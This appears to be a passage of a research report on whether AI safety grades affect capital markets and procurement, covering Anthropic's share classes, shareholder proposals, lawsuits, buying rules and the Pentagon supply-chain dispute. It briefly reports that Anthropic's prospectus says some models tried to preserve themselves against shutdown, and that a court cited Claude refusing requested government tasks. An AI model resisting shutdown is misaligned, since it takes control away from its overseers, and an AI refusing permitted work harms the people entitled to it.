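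In August, a month before Altman's interview, finance chief Sarah Friar told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027, but left open an earlier date if business kept improving. Safety concerns may have ruled out that earlier date, but OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027. Friar also said that the $122 billion from private investors gave the company flexibility, meaning that it had enough money to stay private.

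### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, on 26 October 2026. It divides the company's shares into five classes, which International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One vote a share, together 49.9% on most matters |
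| F | A company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specific matters |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders' votes decide who fills the other three seats and also apply to shareholder proposals. Outside shareholders therefore cannot choose any director without the founders' agreement.

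The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a column by a lawyer who read all seven drafts of the prospectus, reports that the first draft left control with the trust alone. The share gives the founders no extra claim on profits. It has no fixed expiry date and ends only after most of them have left. If their company has fewer than three founders as members for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share.

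Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If the founders cannot reach a decision, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as all other votes. Suppose one founder abstains, the others split three to three, and 80% of all other votes favour a proposal. 80% of the founders' share would also go in favour, and the proposal would pass. Otherwise, an outside shareholder has to persuade at least four founders.

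The trust can replace most of the board but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also argues that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

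This structure could shield poor conduct from criticism, but it could also help safety. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. If most outside shareholders cared only about profit, giving them more votes would make such decisions harder. This protection depends on what the founders want. If they began to put growth first, shareholders who cared about safety could not stop them, and the trust would have to act through the directors it appoints.

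A publisher that wants to influence Anthropic through its owners therefore has more reason to focus on the seven founders and five trustees than on millions of small shareholders. It might also approach the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

### Control at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

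Elon Musk has even more control over SpaceX. Shortly before the listing, he owned 42.5% of the company but held 83.8% of the votes because most of his shares carry ten votes each, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*. He can appoint and remove directors, and nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. Google, now part of Alphabet, also gave its founders shares with extra votes before it went public. Investors in both companies could at least sue in Delaware, where the companies were incorporated, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. SpaceX, which is based in Texas, has restricted that option too.

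Some investors do not mind the lack of a vote, and for those who buy shares because of the founder, it may even be part of why they buy. Joel Shulman, whose firm runs a fund that owns SpaceX shares, told Reuters that he would rather have Musk in control.

### How wide support becomes a defeat

Founders' votes also make it hard to tell from the published result what other shareholders think. At Anthropic, suppose the founders use their 50.1% against a proposal and everyone else votes. If 80% of the other votes support it, the published result is

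**80% × 49.9% = 39.9%**

A newspaper would report that the proposal lost by about 20 percentage points, although four in five of the other votes favoured it. The same level of support looks weaker still at Meta and SpaceX:

| Company | Votes under founders' control | Result if 80% of the other votes are in favour | Highest possible result if the founders oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50.1% | 39.9% | 49.9% |
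| Meta | 61% | 31.2% | 39% |
| SpaceX | 83.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |

The calculation for Anthropic overstates other shareholders' voting power, because the founders also own ordinary Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder's own shares carry 1.6% of all votes. That is about 11% for all seven founders, which leaves other shareholders with about 38.7%. If 80% of those votes favoured a proposal and the founders voted all their shares against it, the proposal would receive only 31% of all votes.

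Low turnout would reduce overall support further. If the founders cast all the votes from their special share but only 70% of the ordinary votes are cast, 80% support among those ordinary votes gives 33% support overall instead of 39.9%.

Investors can estimate support among shareholders other than the founders by dividing the published support by the percentage of votes that the founders do not control. Support of 27.9% at Meta would mean that about 72% of the other votes were in favour, if Zuckerberg opposed the proposal and everyone voted. At a company without a controlling shareholder, the same 27.9% would mean that most investors disagreed with the proposal. Campaigners who report only the total therefore understate their support at controlled companies, and managers who cite it can make widespread dissent look marginal.

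### Putting a question on the ballot

A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, generally lets shareholders place proposals on a listed company's ballot if they meet certain conditions. Under the thresholds that the SEC adopted in 2020, a shareholder must have held at least:

- $25,000 of shares for one year,
- $15,000 for two years, or
- $2,000 for three years.

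Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, could file a proposal from 19 November 2027. If Anthropic holds its annual meetings in spring or early summer, as many American companies do, shareholders would vote on it in 2028. A first-day buyer with $2,000 of shares would have to wait until November 2029 to file. Employees and early backers might qualify sooner if the time they held shares before the listing counts.

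SpaceX shareholders face a much higher threshold. A new Texas rule requires them to own $1 million of shares or 3% of the company, while the federal rule requires $25,000 of shares if they have been held for at least one year. A pension fund can easily afford $1 million of shares, but most individuals and small campaign groups cannot.

The SEC has also changed how companies leave proposals off the ballot. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether they agreed that there were legal grounds to exclude a proposal. In November 2025 the staff largely stopped answering such requests, citing a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown, so companies now have to rely more on their own lawyers.

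A larger share of shareholder proposals reached a vote in the first half of 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends*, although campaigners might have expected companies to exclude more of them once the staff stepped back. Many companies apparently preferred to let shareholders reject the proposals. Companies were especially willing to hold a vote when the topic was unlikely to attract much support.

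Shareholders filed fewer proposals in 2026. EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* counts about 789, down 17% from 951 in 2025, while some estimates put the fall at 40–50%. The rules may soon change again, since the SEC's leaders have raised questions about the future of shareholder proposals.

Average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9%, its highest level in recent years, according to data from the voting-services company Broadridge reported in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). However, only about 7% of proposals won a majority, half the previous year's share. Nearly all of those that passed concerned corporate governance, such as rules for electing directors, and no environmental proposal passed in either year. An investor worried about AI safety might therefore do better to ask for an independent safety committee than for a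 general statement about risk.

### Requests to AI developers

Shareholders gave AI more attention in 2026, but their requests did not always concern the risks most central to the *AI Safety Index*. In June, investors managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, backed them, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026).

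This request partly overlaps with the Index, which considers military use. A poor grade on that indicator would give investors a reason to ask questions. But a company could tell them exactly how it monitors its government customers without doing anything about the Index's weakest domain, the control of systems that might match or exceed human abilities.

Meta's shareholders raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, and the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The shareholders had identified the risk, but their proposals did not prevent the cost. Other investors may now take similar warnings more seriously, but Zuckerberg can still outvote them.

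Support for shareholder proposals at Musk's companies depends heavily on how many votes he has. In November 2025, a proposal challenging him won 49% support at Tesla, where he has no shares with extra votes. Bruce Herbert, whose investment firm Newground filed it, complained that SpaceX's rules close "the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously". Musk has 83.8% of the votes at SpaceX, so a similar proposal there could not win more than 16.2% if he opposed it.

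No founder holds a majority of votes at Microsoft, Amazon or Apple, so investors could win a shareholder vote there if enough of them agreed. Votes at Microsoft and Amazon could also affect OpenAI and Anthropic, because Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic. But a vote asking Amazon to publish what it expects of the AI companies it finances would not oblige Anthropic to meet those expectations.

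### Two record offerings

A low safety grade did not stop xAI's owner, SpaceX, from raising $85.7 billion when it listed in June 2026. The latest edition of the *AI Safety Index* at the time, from December 2025, gave xAI a D. Anthropic, which ranked first in the Index, raised $81.3 billion in November. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to six technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, for a total of $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal.

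SpaceX's figure is higher than Anthropic's $81.3 billion only because it includes extra shares sold to meet demand. Without those shares, SpaceX raised $75 billion. On that basis, Anthropic's offering was about 8% larger and the largest on record.

Investors wanted more of both companies' shares than they could get at the offer price. SpaceX's shares opened at $150, 11% above their offer price of $135. Anthropic had raised its offer price to $83, above the range it first announced, and its shares still opened 34% higher, at $111.50. The bigger jump does not show that investors rewarded the better grade, because it also depends on how cautiously the banks set each price.

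The comparison suggests that grades did not determine who could raise money, but a sample of two companies is too small to prove it. SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet service, so many investors may have bought its shares despite xAI. They may have trusted Musk, expected fast growth or never seen the Index. Perhaps SpaceX would have raised a few billion dollars more with a better grade. To test this, researchers would need a group of similar AI developers that went public at about the same time with different grades, and no such group exists.

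Any such loss would be small if Berk and van Binsbergen are right that shunning badly behaved companies raises their cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points. That would be about $3.8 million a year on the $85.7 billion that SpaceX raised, or about $78 million a year on its whole value of $1.77 trillion at the offer price. Even their much higher figure of 10.6 basis points, based on the industry's count of responsible investors, would add only about $91 million a year to the cost of the $85.7 billion.

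Berg and colleagues found a 2.37% shortfall in returns after MSCI downgrades, which implies a larger loss. If a bad grade had lowered SpaceX's offer price by 2.37%, the company would have raised almost $84 billion, about $2 billion less than it did.

Many buyers of shares also have little freedom to act on a safety grade. A fund that tracks a stock index has to buy whatever the index contains, and Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, after 15 days of trading. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Reuters that most fund managers who pick their own stocks would also find it hard to avoid SpaceX, because they would fall behind the market if its shares soared.

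Some of the money comes from companies that sell to AI developers. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC took part in Anthropic's private sale. Broadcom had also agreed to buy $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, and Google had agreed to buy $30 billion. A chip supplier that refused to invest because of a C+ might lose a customer as well as an investment, so it has more reason than most investors to overlook the grade.

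AI developers still need investors, even though capital is plentiful. At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $69.8 billion it had committed to spend over the next 12 months. But its total commitments, mostly for computing, came to about $895 billion. Internal forecasts at Meta suggest that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. These plans would be vulnerable if many investors became unwilling to finance unsafe developers. At present, investors are willing to provide even more money than the developers need.

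### What a listing reveals

A company that lists in the United States must publish audited accounts and describe the main risks to its business. Anthropic's description runs to about 94 pages. In it, the company warns that the damage from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be too large to insure, and says that some models have tried to preserve themselves when people wanted to shut them down.

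Mowshowitz is less impressed because he thinks the prospectus plays down the danger. In his view, it treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary business risks and mentions the threat to human survival only briefly. This is partly because a prospectus is meant to inform investors about how they could lose money, so a disaster that harms millions of people appears mainly as a liability for the company.

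Disclosure can still improve a ranking. A company that lies on the Future of Life Institute's survey may face only embarrassment, but one that lies in a prospectus risks lawsuits and SEC action. SEC staff also question claims before publication. Anthropic's first draft, for example, based revenue per employee on a projection from recent sales, but the public version used actual revenue over the past year. The Legal 500's columnist attributes changes like this to the staff's comments.

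However, auditors check a company's financial figures, not the quality of its safety tests. A reviewer for the Index can therefore trust Anthropic's reported revenue much more than its description of how well it controls its models.

### The share price as a signal

A listing also gives a company a public share price that moves every trading day. Managers can see within minutes how investors react to an accident or a bad grade, and employees who own shares can see what the reaction costs them. Investors in a private company may not reconsider its value until its next funding round.

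Anthropic's employees will feel such changes more as they become free to sell their shares. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, and the founders and largest holders up to a year. Employees other than the founders, however, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Employees who plan to sell soon have a financial reason to dislike a scandal, but also to dislike an expensive delay to a new model.

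Researchers could compare share prices just before and after the Future of Life Institute publishes new grades. A fall at the worst-ranked company would be stronger evidence that the grades mattered if its rivals' shares did not fall too. But share prices can move for many reasons on the same day, so with only a few AI companies to compare, an effect would have to be large to stand out.

### Lawsuits by shareholders

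Shareholders who cannot win a vote may still succeed in court. In October 2026 Meta announced a plan to issue new non-voting shares, which would have let Zuckerberg sell up to half of his stake while keeping control. Investors including the California State Teachers' Retirement System, a pension fund, sued. In November Meta agreed not to issue the shares until after the trial, which is due to start in April 2027. The case also delayed a planned $60 billion share sale meant to help pay for AI, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*.

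No vote could have stopped the plan against Zuckerberg's wishes. The delay affected the company far more than the economic models predict investors could by selling their shares. But the investors sued to protect their own rights, not the public, arguing that Zuckerberg put undue pressure on the board and that the plan treats ordinary shareholders unfairly. A poor safety grade would not by itself give investors a similar case.

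Another lawsuit dealt more directly with the company's treatment of the public. Meta shareholders accused Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders of failing to oversee how the company handled users' personal data. The leaders settled for $190 million, and the board promised changes that included better protection for whistleblowers, according to Al Bayan's *زوكربيرغ تحت الضغط.. 190 مليون دولار لتفادي المحاكمة التاريخية*. The *AI Safety Index* also grades whistleblower protection. However, the shareholders had first sought $8 billion, and insurance paid the settlement, not the leaders themselves.

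Investors can also sue a company under American securities law if its false statements caused them losses. Suppose a developer tells shareholders that independent experts test every model before release. If it secretly skips the tests and its shares collapse after an accident, the shareholders may have a case. If it had admitted that it did little testing, they would find it much harder to claim that it had misled them. Because the law punishes deception rather than recklessness, it may encourage companies to promise less.

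Shareholder lawsuits could work against rankings that reward openness. A developer might earn a better grade by publishing detailed safety commitments, but shareholders could sue if it breaks them, so its lawyers may advise vaguer language. But the commitments that remain would be more believable, because breaking them could be expensive.

SpaceX has tried to limit such lawsuits. Its shareholders must take disputes to private arbitration and cannot combine their claims in a class action, and few people would pay for a lawyer to recover a small loss alone. Texas law also lets the company block lawsuits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of it. At the offer price, 3% was worth about $53 billion. These restrictions are untested, and lawyers expect a court challenge, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*.

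### Suing over a public purpose

Investors in Anthropic may have one more option, because its legal form requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people affected by the company and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a description of its governance, Anthropic acknowledges that this legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders.

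Under Delaware's corporation law, only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance these interests. If the company is private, those suing must together own at least 2% of its shares. If it is listed, they must together own at least 2% of its shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Listing therefore lowered the threshold at Anthropic from 2% of its shares, worth about $22 billion at the offer price, to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares. A small pension fund could now bring a case. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders would need a stake worth $20 billion if the company reached the $1 trillion valuation that Altman reportedly wanted.

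Winning would still be difficult. The law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgment could have approved that decision. A court probably would not overrule them just because seven reviewers gave the company a C+. Shareholders would have a stronger case if they could show that the directors had never considered the public purpose, and the evidence a ranking's publisher collects might help them do so.

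## Contracts and sales: whether buyers of AI use safety rankings

Shareholders at a founder-controlled company need the founders' agreement to change anything, but customers can stop buying. A business might consider a safety grade when checking a supplier, a government when comparing bids, and an individual when choosing between apps.

### What business buyers ask

Large companies usually send a software supplier a questionnaire before they sign a contract. Many ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the supplier's security controls, or a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security. Since late 2023, buyers have also been able to request a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, which shows that a company has procedures for finding and handling the risks of its AI. A developer could earn this certificate without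 any plan for controlling systems more capable than people, the area where developers scored lowest in the *AI Safety Index*.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a standard questionnaire for AI suppliers in 2025. It covers the supplier's controls, such as how it protects data and models and who has access to them. A buyer can check the answers against documents, which is harder to do with an expert panel's grade.

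eWeek considered what the Index offers business buyers and called it more useful for judging how a supplier is run than for ranking products. It advised purchasing teams to ask for:

- current test results, including independent ones where they exist;
- procedures for responding to incidents;
- monitoring after release;
- an explanation of any important change to the supplier's safety commitments.

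It did not suggest a minimum grade. But the Index could help a buyer decide what to ask. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approach certain danger thresholds. A buyer could ask each company why.

Many buyers have more immediate worries than safety rankings. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* lists reliability, security and business value as the challenges in adopting AI. Buyers also worry about losing access. In the summer of 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone, according to a technology executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.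 A purchasing manager who lost a model overnight will probably ask about backup suppliers before safety grades.

Darendeli and colleagues found that corporate customers in other industries have dropped suppliers with low responsibility ratings. AI buyers could do the same, but the advice to buyers described here does little to encourage it.

### Few buyers, large contracts

A publisher could affect a developer's revenue by persuading relatively few business customers. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the 12 months to 30 September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. About 250 of them each brought in at least $10 million.

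Customers above the $100,000 mark provided 74% of revenue over those 12 months, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, according to the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic*. That averages roughly $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one. A campaign would have to persuade more than 9,000 small customers to leave to match the loss of one average large customer.

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On average, each paid about $1.7 billion, as much as nine million people would pay for Claude Pro over the same period at $20 a month. Anthropic did not name these customers (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*), so a publisher of safety rankings would first have to identify them. Anthropic is also becoming less dependent on any one buyer.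 In 2025 its two largest customers each accounted for 12% of revenue, and in the first nine months of 2026 none accounted for more than 10%.

Cloud companies may have even more influence over what businesses buy. Anthropic made 48% of its sales in the first half of 2026 through cloud companies' online marketplaces, where businesses can also buy competing models. If Amazon displayed a safety grade next to each model, buyers would see it while choosing, as shoppers saw the Fair Trade label on the coffee bins. But the cloud companies have mixed motives. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and also sell rival models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that they earned about 16 cents on every dollar of Anthropic's marketplace sales in 2025.

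### Turning grades into a buying rule

A buyer who wants to use the Index has to decide how. With the Summer 2026 grades, the choice of rule matters a great deal:

| Rule | Developers that qualify |
|---|---|
| B or better | None |
| C+ or better | Anthropic |
| C or better | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| D+ or better | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| The bidder with the higher score wins | One of any two |

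A buyer that requires a B cannot buy from any of the nine developers. If it needs AI, it will waive the rule, and developers that expect this have no reason to improve. The rule could work as a future target, since Anthropic is only 0.34 points short of a B, but the buyer would have to announce the date in advance and enforce the rule from then on.

A minimum grade of C excludes six developers but gives Anthropic and OpenAI little reason to improve. Developers close to the cutoff have the strongest incentive. Google DeepMind scored 2.01 and a C begins at 2.0, so it could fail to qualify if one reviewer became slightly stricter. xAI would have to triple its score to qualify, and might decide that the contract isn't worth it.

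A rule of preferring the higher-ranked bidder affects every contest between two graded developers with different scores, however good or bad they are. It also gives the leader a reason to stay ahead. But a buyer who applied it strictly would choose Z.ai over Alibaba Cloud because of a difference of 0.01 points, even if Alibaba Cloud charged half as much.

Buyers can avoid this by counting the grade as one part of a total score. Suppose a hospital group awards up to 50 points for price, 40 for quality and 10 for safety. The cheapest bid gets all 50 price points, and a bid that costs 10% more gets 50 ÷ 1.1, or about 45. For safety, the group divides each Index score by 4.3, the value of an A+, and multiplies by ten. Anthropic gets 6.2 safety points, OpenAI 5.3 and xAI 1.5.

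If the products are equally good, Anthropic can charge about 1.8% more than OpenAI, or 10% more than xAI, and still tie. If OpenAI matched Anthropic's score, it could charge up to about $180,000 more on a $10 million contract. One hospital group would not change OpenAI's conduct, but OpenAI could charge up to $18 million more in total across 100 buyers with similar contracts and the same formula.

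Anyone writing such a rule also has to deal with several practical problems:

- **Changing grades.** OpenAI had a C+ in the December 2025 edition and a C in the July 2026 edition. A contract that lasts three years should state which edition counts and what happens if the grade falls.
- **Hidden developers.** Many businesses buy AI inside another company's software. The coding company Cursor, for instance, built its Composer 2.5 model on one from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that the Index does not grade. The rule must say whose grade counts and how to treat a developer without one.
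- **Irrelevant domains.** A bank may care more about how a supplier tests its models and reports incidents than about its overall grade. It could use the grades for risk assessment and information sharing instead.
- **Paperwork.** A supplier can raise its grade partly by publishing more documents, so the buyer should also ask for test results on the model it plans to use.

### Rules for public buyers

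Government agencies have less freedom than private companies to set their own buying criteria. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees American federal agencies' spending, issued memorandum M-25-22, which told agencies buying AI to favour American products, avoid depending on one supplier and stop suppliers from training public models on confidential government data without consent. In July 2025 an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, added that agencies should buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Neither document gives a supplier credit for its place in a safety ranking.

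European Union law makes it difficult for public buyers to use a company-wide grade. Under the 2014 procurement directive, authorities must choose a winner using criteria that relate to what they are buying. The directive's preamble adds that they should not require bidders to have a general social or environmental responsibility policy. A city buying a translation tool could reward a bidder for testing that tool thoroughly, but would probably struggle to defend extra points for the bidder's plans to control future superhuman systems. Model contract clauses for buying AI, which an EU-backed group of public buyers updated in 2025, also focus on the product, covering matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

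Britain's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, also requires criteria to relate to the subject of the contract. Public bodies must choose the "most advantageous" bid, which need not be the cheapest, so they can reward safety where it affects the service. They can also exclude a supplier that threatens national security.

European and British authorities are therefore more likely to use a publisher's work if it offers evidence on particular products, or separate grades for practices that affect those products, rather than a single grade for the whole company.

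### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most important public conflict over the terms on which a government buys AI ended with the buyer penalising a developer for its restrictions. The US Department of Defense, now renamed the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two:

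- no mass surveillance of Americans;
- no lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that attack without human control.

Talks collapsed in February 2026, and President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 4 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified the company that he had designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The government normally reserves that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Defense Department.

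Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, explained its position on CNBC in November. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two Anthropic describes. Michael argued that because the department's suppliers include weapons developers, a model they cannot use is a risk to its supply chain.

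Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and won only one case. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In her view, the government wanted to make a public example of the company, which violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

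On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through Claude's training, and that Claude had already refused some tasks government users requested. The department could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

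Some of the evidence was weaker than this suggests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after installing it, and that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

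Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's interpretation, a contractor must accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until Anthropic wins, contractors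 that use Claude in government work risk breaching their contracts.

### What the restrictions cost Anthropic

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has tested that estimate. The company also warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

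Even so, Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but the company could clearly afford to lose this customer. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have given in.

The Pentagon also did not stop using Claude immediately. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. A buyer that condemns a supplier may still have trouble replacing it.

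The Index and the Pentagon push developers in opposite directions on military use. The Summer 2026 edition added an indicator on the subject, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic establish stronger safeguards. Reviewers credited Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Following the institute's advice might raise Anthropic's grade, but it would give the Pentagon another reason to exclude the company.

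### How rivals responded

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon late on Friday 27 February, just after the talks with Anthropic failed. The News International's *ChatGPT or ‘QuitGPT’?* reports that the agreement allowed the military to use OpenAI's models on classified networks for "all lawful uses". The Pentagon therefore still had access to a frontier model despite Anthropic's refusal, and a developer that sets limits alone can lose the contract to a competitor.

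After heavy criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He said the company was working with the department to make clear that the department could not use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not rely on OpenAI's services under the revised terms. This brought OpenAI closer to one of Anthropic's two limits. Criticism came from customers and also from employees of AI developers, who signed letters about military work.

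Google DeepMind and Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, once banned military uses but gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI and Mistral seek defence partnerships too. The Pentagon therefore has several possible suppliers, and each knows that a competitor might accept terms it refuses.

### From ChatGPT to Claude

Many individual users reacted to the dispute by leaving OpenAI, while the Pentagon signed a deal with it. US uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped 295% from Friday 27 February, the day of the deal, to Saturday, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* (Singh, 2026). The average daily change over the previous month had been 9%.

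A 295% increase in uninstalls could still involve only a small share of users. If 10,000 people had uninstalled the app on Friday, the increase would mean 39,500 uninstalls on Saturday, out of hundreds of millions of users worldwide. The published figures do not include the actual number of uninstalls.

Downloads allow a clearer comparison of the two apps. ChatGPT's American downloads fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, which left them about 17% below Friday's level. Claude's rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, so they roughly doubled in two days. Another research firm, Appfigures, estimated that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time. Claude climbed more than 20 places in Apple's American App Store after 22 February, reached first place on Saturday and was still there on Monday.

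An Anthropic spokesperson said Claude's free active users had increased by more than 60% since the start of the year and its paid subscribers had more than doubled, according to Newsmax's *Claude Tops ChatGPT in Apple App Store* (2026). Some of this growth came before the dispute, and Anthropic had also advertised Claude during the Super Bowl in February, promising to keep it free of advertisements. The sudden change over one weekend is therefore better evidence of the dispute's effect than the growth since January.

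A boycott called QuitGPT had also begun in early February, before the Pentagon deal. Its organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the immigration authorities' use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. The boycott gave people who disliked the deal an obvious way to respond.

The *AI Safety Index* probably did not start the movement. The December 2025 edition, the latest at the time, gave both OpenAI and Anthropic a C+, so the letter grades gave users no reason to switch. QuitGPT's organisers even recommended Google's Gemini as one alternative, although Google DeepMind had only a C. Users were responding to a specific event that they could understand without reading a report.

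How long the effect lasted is less clear. ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell from more than 50% at the start of 2026 to 46.4% on 31 May, according to Sensor Tower figures cited in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026). The boycott may have contributed, but *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) notes that consumers were also increasingly choosing Gemini. Users who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini moved to a developer with a lower grade than OpenAI.

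ChatGPT could also lose market share without losing users, because the whole market was growing. It had more than a billion monthly users in June and passed a billion weekly users by August. The backlash embarrassed OpenAI and may have helped change the terms of its deal, but the company kept growing.

### Switching costs and model quality

Individual users could react within a day because switching took almost no effort. They could install a free app in a minute and keep ChatGPT on their phones in case they changed their minds. A company that has built its customer service or software development around one model has to test the replacement, rewrite instructions and check how the new supplier handles data before switching.

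In a survey of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut down its service the next day. But that figure reflects the harm from losing a supplier suddenly, not the difficulty of a planned switch. Many companies already use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out, according to Sacra. Few customers seem to be locked in by contract either. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

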